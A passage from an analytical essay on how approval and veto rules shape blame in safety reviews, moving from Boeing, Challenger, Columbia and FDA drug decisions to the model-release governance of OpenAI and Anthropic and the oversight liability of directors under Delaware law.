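In their comments, the certifiers blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role as Boeing experts and FAA representatives, so some of what they called undue pressure may have been ordinary deadline pressure. Interviews the FAA conducted in 2021 suggest the same. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* reports that certifiers described pressure that wasn't necessarily overt and sometimes came from fellow engineers who wanted to stay on schedule. One said, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it."

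The FAA spoke to only 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 certifiers. The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% of the 32, about 11 people, raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. The FAA was concerned enough to write to Boeing. In the letter, which Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes, an FAA manager said that Boeing's structure seemed to strongly influence how it appointed and managed certifiers.

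Pressure on Boeing's certifiers has been hard to remove. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* reports that 44% of certifiers described undue pressure in a 2019 survey, taken after both 737 MAX crashes while the whole fleet was grounded. In Boeing's next survey, 49% said that management interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had got worse. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*, the FAA later renewed Boeing's certification authority for three years instead of the usual five, and asked the company to protect certifiers whose concerns threatened a schedule or budget.

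Surveys can't show whether pressure changed any particular decision. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, involved software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that at least four certifiers wrote, approved or received internal documents recording this, and found no sign that any of them told the FAA. They may have feared the consequences of speaking up, overlooked the result in a long document, or assumed somebody else had passed it on.

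Boeing and the FAA were quick to blame the pilots after the first crash, according to the committee. Boeing's management later took much of the blame, and the company removed Muilenburg in December 2019. The people whose job was to check received much less blame. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, quotes a survey in which FAA employees thought that "no one at FAA" had taken responsibility for the aircraft or been held accountable.

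### Challenger and the duty to prove danger

The best-documented case of a reviewer changing a no to a yes preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, in which all seven crew members died. Each shuttle launch needed a series of approvals. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and NASA officials at successive levels then endorsed the certificates. If a contractor said nothing, the shuttle was supposed to stay on the ground.

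The contractor Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to contain hot gas. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs a teleconference on the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching if the rings were below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, because they feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal in time. The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F.

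At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy rejected the engineers' reasoning and George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. But Hardy also said he would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could still have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation or by not answering.

Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said that management had to decide. He asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. One of them, Joseph Kilminster, read the reasons to NASA and sent a signed copy at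 Hardy's request.

Lund later testified, in explaining why he had changed his mind, that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the reversal until days later. Boisjoly felt the same change in the tone of the meeting.

The engineers could not have met this standard. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he had no data to do so. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that even a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of the six held. A one-in-six chance of disaster is far too high for a crewed flight, but nobody could have proved beforehand that such a flight would end in disaster.

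Participants disagreed about how much pressure there had been. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. There was also a real scientific dispute, since gas had leaked past a seal on an earlier flight at 75°F. The commission still concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

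Fear of blame did make one participant more cautious. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told NASA officials that night that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions for which the motor was qualified. His caution fits the simple prediction about approval rules. But Kilminster normally signed for Thiokol, so McDonald's fear did not determine the company's decision.

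Kilminster's signature reassured people higher up. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned early the next morning that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch. When the commission asked why he had not passed this on, he said he had seen the signed document, which indicated that the temperature would not be a significant problem. The officials who made the final decision said they never heard about the objections. J.A. Thomas, the launch director, testified that the launch would not have gone ahead if they had.

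NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the commission's finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to inform senior shuttle officials. The people who gave the final approval received less blame because nobody had told them. Blame therefore depended on knowledge as well as authority, which gives senior officials some reason to prefer not to hear about disagreements among their subordinates.

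### From approval to veto without a change in the rules

NASA's written procedure on 27 January 1986 was the same as for earlier flights. NASA still needed Thiokol's approval, but an engineer inside Thiokol could now at most veto the launch, and only by proving it was dangerous. At the end of the teleconference, a Marshall official asked whether anyone disagreed with the recommendation to launch. Nobody answered, and preparations continued.

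Vague language can have the same effect. On the morning of the launch, ice covered parts of the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that pieces might hit it. Robert Glaysher, a vice president of the company, recalled telling NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Under a strict approval rule, that statement would count as a refusal. But Arnold Aldrich, who ran the meeting, noted that Glaysher had not asked or insisted that NASA stop the launch. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering, said the statement had not sounded like Rockwell's usual way of refusing.

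The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but thought that NASA had again appeared to ask a contractor to prove a launch unsafe. The obvious remedy is to accept only "go" or "no-go", a rule that General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, described from his own experience of launch conferences. This rule stops people from mistaking doubt for consent, but it wouldn't have helped with Thiokol, which eventually said "go".

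Repeated exceptions also change a default from holding to going ahead. After a seal eroded badly in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, which should have grounded the shuttle until the problem was resolved. Mulloy, who managed the boosters, waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger, so the shuttle kept flying. The most senior officials did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

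Seventeen years later, NASA engineers faced a similar reversal over the shuttle Columbia. Foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing during the launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit to assess the damage, but managers refused. The accident investigation board found that the engineers had been expected to show that the damage was dangerous, when normally they would have had to show that the shuttle was safe. They needed the pictures to show the danger, but couldn't get them without showing it first. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its seven crew members.

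In this case the default did favour going ahead, because Columbia was already in orbit and would return unless someone intervened. But NASA had relaxed its approval standard long before. The design rules said that the fuel tank should shed no debris, yet debris damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they would have struggled to clear that flight if they had known what the tank would shed. But after the shuttle landed safely, similar damage became easier to accept.

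The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that the shuttle's separate safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support", even when they had the tools for a better assessment. The board put much of the blame on NASA as an organisation, and PBS (2003) reported the board's conclusion that the agency lacked an independent safety programme and a system of checks and balances. Safety staff who depend on the programme they are checking may go along with it without being ordered to.

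### Frances Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, made a veto rule work like an approval rule, the reverse of what happened at NASA. She joined the agency in August 1960, when the 1938 law, with its sixty-day deadline for objections, was still in force. In September, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, under the brand name Kevadon.

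Kelsey and her colleagues thought the evidence of safety was poor. Before the sixty days ran out, she wrote to Merrell that its application was incomplete. The company had to send more information, and a new sixty-day period began. Kelsey repeated this each time the answers fell short. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal linking thalidomide to nerve damage, and asked Merrell about it. She also wanted evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, although she did not yet know that it caused birth defects.

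Merrell contacted the FDA dozens of times and complained to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her. In November 1961, the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Merrell gave up its application the following March, more than a year after the original deadline. The drug harmed some 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States, where Merrell had already given it to many doctors for supposed trials.

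The 1938 law put the burden of proof on the company, so Kelsey never had to show that thalidomide was dangerous. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, worked under an approval rule but felt they had to prove danger. The comparison suggests that the burden of proof can matter more than the default.

The procedure required effort from the reviewer. If Kelsey had been ill, overloaded or less stubborn, thalidomide would have gone on sale without anyone at the FDA approving it. She also needed superiors who would tolerate months of complaints. Her case shows that a reviewer can keep objecting under a veto rule despite the incentive to let a product through, but one exceptional person is weak evidence of how most reviewers would behave.

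The Washington Post ran Kelsey's story on its front page in July 1962, and in August President Kennedy gave her the government's highest civilian award. She went on to lead the FDA's new branch for drug trials and worked at the agency until 2005. She received credit for holding up the drug because other countries had released it and seen the harm it did. If every country had waited, she might have remained an obscure official who had kept a sleeping pill off the market for a year and a half.

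Later FDA staff who raised alarms were treated worse than Kelsey. Lurie and Wolfe mention a medical officer who wrote to the Washington Post in 1998 with concerns about drug approvals and was asked to resign, though the request was later withdrawn. Unlike Kelsey, the drug-safety officer David Graham accused his own agency of a mistake, saying publicly in 2004 that the review system was broken. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a senior official called his research "junk science", and others tried to discredit him in anonymous calls to the group protecting him as a whistleblower.

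### When FDA superiors overrule their staff

FDA reviewers usually recommend a decision, and a more senior official makes it. The journalist David Willman described two drugs that the FDA approved in 1997 despite staff warnings. FDA specialists had found that the blood pressure drug Posicor might fatally disrupt the heart's rhythm, and medical officers had warned repeatedly that the painkiller Duract could damage the liver. Both drugs left the market within about a year. Reports listed Posicor as a suspected cause of 100 deaths, which does not prove that it caused them.

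Later disputes became public at the time of the decision. In 2016, Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The main study had only 12 patients, and the review team did not think it showed a benefit. Ellis Unger, a senior official who agreed with the team, appealed to the FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, who let Woodcock's decision stand. Patients' families had campaigned hard for the drug and welcomed the approval. Critics blamed Woodcock by name, but she kept her job and became acting commissioner in 2021.

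The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 divided the FDA's staff. The agency's statisticians and nearly all the members of an outside panel opposed it, while the head of the neuroscience office supported it. Senior officials approved the drug because it reduced deposits in the brain, although there was no clear evidence that it slowed the disease. Three outside advisers resigned in protest. Woodcock asked the inspector general to investigate, and a congressional inquiry later criticised the conduct of the manufacturer, Biogen, and the FDA's unusually close work with the company. Most of the public blame therefore went to the agency's leaders and Biogen, and little to the reviewers.

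Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, twice overruled staff on Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. He approved it for four- and five-year-olds in 2023 and for most other patients in 2024, even though a large trial had missed its main goal by then. In 2025, two teenage patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. Critics blamed both the manufacturer, Sarepta, and Marks, who had already left the agency in a dispute over vaccines. The FDA later limited the treatment to patients who can walk.

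In each of these disputes, the person who overruled the staff drew much of the criticism. This fits the medical officer's explanation of why superiors would rather change a reviewer's mind than overrule them. A written override lets everyone see who made the decision, but when a reviewer gives in, the file makes it appear that they agreed. A rule that lets management overrule a reviewer only in writing, and publishes the override, should therefore make it harder for managers to shift blame onto reviewers. It might also increase private pressure on reviewers to agree beforehand.

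Overrides in the other direction became more visible in 2025. Vinay Prasad, who took over Marks's centre that May, restricted two new Covid vaccines to older people and those at higher risk, although the agency's reviewers had favoured approving them more widely. In February 2026, the FDA refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, in a letter that Prasad signed. News reports said he had overruled staff who were ready to begin the review. The agency reversed the decision about a week later, after a public outcry.

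Prasad attracted personal blame for these decisions, and for a hold on a product already in use. In July 2025, after the deaths, the FDA pressed Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. Some patients' families and political commentators attacked Prasad, who left the agency at the end of the month and returned within two weeks. Holds can evidently be as conspicuous as releases when a well-known company or an organised group of patients opposes them. It is less clear that fear of blame motivated Prasad's restrictions, since he had argued for stricter evidence for years before joining the FDA.

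### The holds that nobody investigates

Inquiries usually start after a disaster, so they are far better at finding wrongful releases than wrongful holds. They also make warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose engineers object to 100 launches, 4% of which would end in disaster, and managers overrule them half the time. On average, two launches fail, and two inquiries find that managers ignored a correct warning. Nobody investigates the 48 launches that go well despite the warnings, or the 50 that managers held back, about 48 of which would also have gone well.

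The managers in this example might still be wrong to launch, because a 4% chance of killing a crew is very high. But someone who read only the inquiries would think the engineers were always right, and would not know how much was lost through their caution. Rockwell's concern about ice shows how easily the other cases go unnoticed. The ice did not cause the Challenger accident, and if the O-rings had held, few people would have heard about Rockwell's warning or NASA's response to it.

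An earlier decision to delay Challenger attracted far less attention. NASA had planned to launch on 27 January but postponed the flight by a day because of high crosswinds, and the delay moved the launch into the cold. The postponement may well have been right on the evidence available, and nobody can know whether the shuttle would have survived on the 27th. Still, investigators had little reason to ask whether the wind limit was too strict.

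Confidentiality also hides wrongful holds. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA disclosed almost nothing about why it rejected drugs, partly because its own regulations limited what it could reveal. Outsiders could read reviewers' evaluations of approved drugs on the agency's website, but could not check whether a refusal was sensible.

Surveys avoid part of this problem because researchers can run them without waiting for something to go wrong. Lurie and Wolfe asked about wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals in the same way, which makes their survey more useful on this point than many larger studies. But they recorded only the opinions of doctors who had reviewed the drugs. Continuing to test a random sample of held products would give a better measure. An AI developer could do this more easily than a drug regulator, since it can keep testing an unreleased model without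 giving it to the public. The tests would still miss any harm or benefit that appears only when millions of people use the model.

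## Who approves and who can block a release at AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for deciding whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the advice of the internal safety reviewers, but a committee of directors can block the release. Anthropic's chief executive can release a model only if one designated employee agrees and, in one situation, the board and a separate trust agree too.

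### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Before a release, staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If a model reaches "High" capability, for example because it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI may not release it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group judges whether the safeguards do so, and can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

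Up to this point the process resembles an approval rule, since the model stays inside the company until somebody finds the safeguards good enough. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The group's power here is only advisory, because its objections can't hold a release.

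Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so management could penalise a member who recommends too many delays by replacing them within a year. However, OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasons, and most employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. There is therefore at least an internal record if the chief executive overrules the group.

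The group itself approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could come about and decides, in ambiguous cases, whether the framework covers a model. For a borderline model, the decision about coverage could matter more than any advice, because a model outside the framework skips this review. The group also depends on other people for its evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disputes this and says the team remains.

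OpenAI may soon change these rules. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One reason was that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September, still under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was working on another framework, for the safety documents it wants staff to produce before continuing major training runs. The announcements about the two frameworks do not establish whether the chief executive will keep the final decision.

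### The committee that can stop OpenAI

The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that management would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could "delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". This power is a veto because a launch goes ahead unless the directors object.

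In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object after signing a memorandum with OpenAI about who would control safety. Paragraph 11 lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release.

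The 2025 wording is stronger than the 2024 wording. The 2024 version allowed a delay "until safety concerns are addressed", which implies that the committee must name its concerns, and management could argue that it has addressed them. The 2025 version allows a halt without that condition. The memorandum also gives the power to the committee without mentioning the full board, and it makes clear that a model can be held back even if it passes the company's tests. The 2024 version was a blog post that OpenAI could have edited, whereas a court in San Francisco can now settle disputes about the terms. OpenAI must also notify the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority.

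These provisions describe a veto, but paragraph 9 provides for a contract that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This appears to mean that OpenAI can't release a model until the committee approves it, whereas under paragraph 11 it can release one unless the committee blocks it.

This reading may be wrong. The right is to be "consistent with current practice", and OpenAI had publicly described that practice as a power to delay. The word "effective" could mean that management seeks the committee's agreement because the committee could otherwise stop the launch. The drafters also knew how to write an explicit approval rule, since paragraph 7 requires the nonprofit's "prior written approval" before the company sells itself or changes its mission, among other things. No paragraph requires written approval for a model.

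Two other documents also suggest that the committee can halt a release but that its approval isn't required. The terms listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include the power to halt releases but no approval right. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet Californian and European law, was published seven months after the memorandum. It refers readers to the part of the Preparedness Framework in which the chief executive decides. It requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks but doesn't mention the committee's consent to a release.

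The committee probably has a veto that management treats with some respect. But a contract between two parts of the same organisation might require the committee's recorded approval, and a press release and a framework for regulators could easily leave that contract out. If the directors had no time to review a model, it could be released under a veto rule but not under an approval rule.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

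The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions" among the duties of one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy doesn't define "relevant", and the officer also makes the judgment calls about what the policy means, so the officer seems to decide which releases need their approval.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones. Internal experts draft it and other staff criticise it. The officer and the chief executive, who must also both sign off here, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for any planned releases. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them.

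A Risk Report does not accompany each release, and many of the models it covers are already on sale. If the two of them refused to sign, Anthropic would miss a publication date, but nothing in the policy would automatically withdraw a model. The officer's separate approval of deployments is therefore the one that can hold a launch. (Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but the policy assigns nobody in particular to approve that analysis.)

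After signing, the chief executive and the officer "promptly" send the report and the internal criticism to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. This gives both bodies notice but not a veto. A board can always overrule or dismiss a chief executive, but the policy doesn't give either body time to object before the decision takes effect.

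The rule changes if Anthropic's case depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the report, so either can hold up the decision by itself, even just by not responding.

It makes sense to require more approvals here, because any company in a race can argue that its competitors would do it anyway. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must then announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but it doesn't need the board's consent.

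The weak point in Anthropic's version is that the board and the trust must approve only if marginal risk "plays a major role", and the people best placed to judge that are the chief executive and the officer, whose report it is. A management team that wanted to avoid the two extra approvals could argue that the models are safe in absolute terms and mention competitors only in passing. At least 200 employees see the full report and can complain anonymously that Anthropic has broken its policy, which gives some protection. The board and the trust would also read the report soon afterwards and could object that they should have had a vote.

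Outside reviewers can comment publicly but cannot approve or block a release. Anthropic must commission at least one when the public version of a report omits important information and the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research or is already dramatically speeding it up. The trust approves the choice of reviewer and can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, and they can criticise the company's conduct as well as its reasoning. The policy requires reviewers to have "reputational and other incentives" to be candid and an income that does not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. Fox and Van Weelden's model of overseers supports requiring such incentives as well as independence, since independence alone did not make the overseers in the model object.

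### The powers side by side

The table classifies each power by its default. "Management" includes the chief executive unless a cell names the chief executive separately.

| Power | Kind | Who proposes | Who must sign | Who can stop it | What the reviewer's silence means | Whose name is on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** Safety Advisory Group reviews a release | Advice | Management | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | The release can go ahead | The decision-maker's, with the group's reasons on file |
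| **OpenAI:** committee halts a release | Veto | Management | Nobody on the committee | The committee | The release goes ahead | The committee's, if it halts |
| **OpenAI:** committee's "effective approval right" | Unclear | Management | The committee, if this is true approval | The committee | Unclear | The committee's, if it signs |
| **OpenAI:** board reverses a decision | Veto, possibly after release | Management | Nobody on the board | The board | The decision stands | The board's, if it reverses |
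| **Anthropic:** officer approves a deployment | Approval | Management | The officer | The officer | No release | The officer's |
| **Anthropic:** ordinary Risk Report | Approval | Internal experts | Chief executive and officer | Apparently either | No approved report | Both signatories' |
| **Anthropic:** board and trust receive that report | Notification | Chief executive and officer | Nobody further | Nobody, under this policy | Plans go ahead | The two signatories' |
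| **Anthropic:** report that relies on marginal risk | Approval | Chief executive and officer | Board and trust as well | Either body | The decision waits | All of them |

Neither company requires its reviewers to prove danger. OpenAI's committee can halt a model that has passed every threshold, so it doesn't have to prove the model unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers were expected to do before the Challenger launch. Anthropic's reports must explain whether the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits", which at least makes the people who want to go ahead explain why. Before February 2026, Anthropic asked the narrower question of whether its models' risks were acceptable, and it had committed to keeping them acceptable whatever its rivals did. Weighing benefits takes account of what is lost when a release is wrongly held, but it also gives the signatories more room to justify a release.

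### What Delaware law punishes

Delaware's courts are lenient towards directors who make bad decisions, and both companies are Delaware corporations, although their directors might still fear lawsuits as well as bad press. Under the *business judgment rule*, a court presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in what they believed were the company's interests. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court won't consider whether the decision was wise, even if it turned out badly.

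In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held a board liable for approving the sale of a company after a two-hour meeting with almost no documents. The state legislature responded the next year by letting companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith, and most large companies have done so.

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, including a conscious decision not to act. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that the rule doesn't apply when directors have failed to act without deciding anything. The law therefore distinguishes directors who considered the matter from those who didn't, rather than acts from omissions, as people do in vignette experiments.

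Directors who never considered a danger face a separate kind of claim, named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. The judge said directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, though he thought this was possibly the hardest claim in company law to win. Under later rulings, a shareholder must show that the board acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring what it learned from one.

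For two decades courts dismissed nearly all such claims early. Then in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report problems to it. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board minutes contained no sign that directors had heard about them.

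A judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors in 2021, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and it treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Neither case reached a trial, so the rulings show only what can get such a lawsuit started.

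### Is silence safer than a vote?

Suppose testers at an AI company find that a new model can help attackers break into hospital networks. The company then sells the model, and someone uses it for such an attack. The directors' exposure depends on what they did beforehand.

If directors read the test results, questioned management about the safeguards and voted to release, the business judgment rule should protect them. It should protect them equally if they held the same discussion and the minutes recorded "no objection", because they decided not to intervene. If they heard a safety warning and moved on without discussing it, a shareholder could argue that they consciously ignored a danger. If they never heard the warning because nobody reports on safety to the board, their position is similar to that of Blue Bell's directors.

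In Delaware, a recorded vote is safer for directors than an unexplained silence. Shareholders can demand to see board minutes before they sue, and in both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the lack of safety discussions in the board's records became evidence against the directors. This gives directors a reason to record a decision even when a veto rule makes it easy to stay silent.

But the law gives directors more incentive to discuss safety than to make the right decision. A board that hears a safety report every quarter can probably defeat a claim that it had no oversight system, even if it approves every release. OpenAI's committee already has regular briefings, and Anthropic's board gets its Risk Reports, so both boards look much better on this point than Blue Bell's or Boeing's did. Directors also have some reason to prefer a vague report to an alarming one, because they can't consciously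 ignore a warning unless it is clear.

Another limit is that oversight claims usually concern breaches of the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee mortgage losses, because such losses were an ordinary business risk. Ice cream makers and aircraft manufacturers work under detailed safety rules, while an AI developer could release a dangerous model without breaking any. California has narrowed this gap with a frontier AI law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If OpenAI's directors knowingly let the company ignore its Frontier Governance Framework, a shareholder could point to a breach of law as well as bad judgment.

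The person with the strongest claim may also be unable to bring it. Any damages from an oversight suit go to the company, not to the hospital's patients. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to bring such a suit. The Delaware Department of Justice points out that the state's Attorney General represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The Attorney General, an elected official with many other duties, would have to decide that the committee's failure was bad enough to take to court.

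Directors face even less legal danger from a wrongful hold. A reasoned decision to delay a model is an ordinary business judgment. At OpenAI, the directors of the business may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety questions, so an investor who lost money on a delayed launch would have little basis for a claim. The mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. A delay that deprives people of a useful medical tool could conflict with that, but it's hard to imagine who would sue over it.

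If lawsuits were a director's only worry, the blame for a wrongful hold would be close to zero and the release threshold would be very low. In practice, the business judgment rule, the exemptions and insurance also keep the risk of personal liability for a wrongful release small. Cautious or deferential directors are probably responding mainly to management, colleagues and the press.

### Who would answer for a mistake at OpenAI

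The chief executive would be the first person blamed for a wrongful release, because the record would show that they made the decision and accepted the remaining risk. They could share the blame with the Safety Advisory Group's members if the group had recommended the release. If it had objected, the chief executive would be as open to blame as the senior FDA officials who overruled their staff, and so has the same reason to settle disagreements in private first.

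The committee is in a more awkward position than most veto-holders. It can't defend its silence by saying that the model passed the thresholds, because its power explicitly covers such models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend every meeting of the business's board and must receive all the safety information that its directors get, so he would find it hard to claim ignorance. If people blame a silent veto-holder as they would a lifeguard who failed to act, these terms give them more reason to do so. Still, no document obliges the committee to halt a release above a stated level of risk, so its members could reply that they had used their discretion.

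OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its most capable models in Europe, and OpenAI assigns oversight of their most serious risks in the EU to the subsidiary's own board. Outsiders would then have to divide blame among a chief executive, an advisory group, a committee and a board in Dublin.

It would be easier to tell who was responsible for a wrongful hold at OpenAI. The advisory group can't impose one, so it must come from the chief executive, the committee or the board. If the committee halted a launch that the chief executive wanted, everyone in the company would know who had done it. Management can't easily retaliate against the chair, whom the California Attorney General's memorandum bars from the business's board. Other committee members have less distance from the business, since only one nonprofit director besides the chair had to stay off its board within a year of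 the restructuring. Anyone who serves on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each.

### Who would answer for a mistake at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the blame for a wrongful release falls on fewer people. The officer approves the deployment, and the chief executive and the officer both sign the assessment behind it. The officer's approval therefore protects the chief executive less than it would under a pure approval rule, because outsiders can see both signatures. The board and the trust could truthfully say that nobody had asked for their consent. That defence would weaken with time, because they could have pressed management to withdraw the model once they had read the report. They would not have this defence if the release had depended on marginal risk, because they would then have approved it themselves.

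The officer would be responsible for a wrongful hold, and few people outside Anthropic would hear of it. The policy sets no deadline for the officer's decision and doesn't require a published explanation of a refusal, so the officer could quietly hold a model for weeks. But the officer works for the company whose release is delayed. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report a breach of the policy. Declining to approve a launch doesn't count as reporting a breach, and the policy doesn't guarantee that an officer who does so will keep the job.

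## What AI safety reviewers have done so far

Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. In November 2025 he told the Associated Press that the committee could request a delay until the company had taken certain safety measures. He would not say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He answered the question in 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

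### Delays that the committee requested

Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". It had asked for more data before its final review many other times, and waiting for the data had delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and points out that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee used its power.

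The requests for data may be more informative than the two formal delays. Under a pure veto rule, management could have sent the data late and launched on schedule unless the directors objected. Management held the models back instead, so OpenAI seems to require the committee's final review before a launch, which is closer to an approval rule than most of its published documents suggest. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide in much the same way, by asking for more data. But management may have waited only as a courtesy, and it could choose not to wait when a launch mattered more.

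The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee. It could also mean that the committee asked for delays only when OpenAI's own safety staff already wanted one, or when an extra week made no commercial difference.

### Delays that the company announced

OpenAI has also announced delays itself. In July 2025 Altman postponed the company's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, about a week before its planned launch. He wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) notes that this was the second postponement. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so OpenAI had good reason to be careful. It released the model in August. Altman wrote "we", so outsiders can't tell who first wanted the delay. It could be one of the two that Kolter mentioned.

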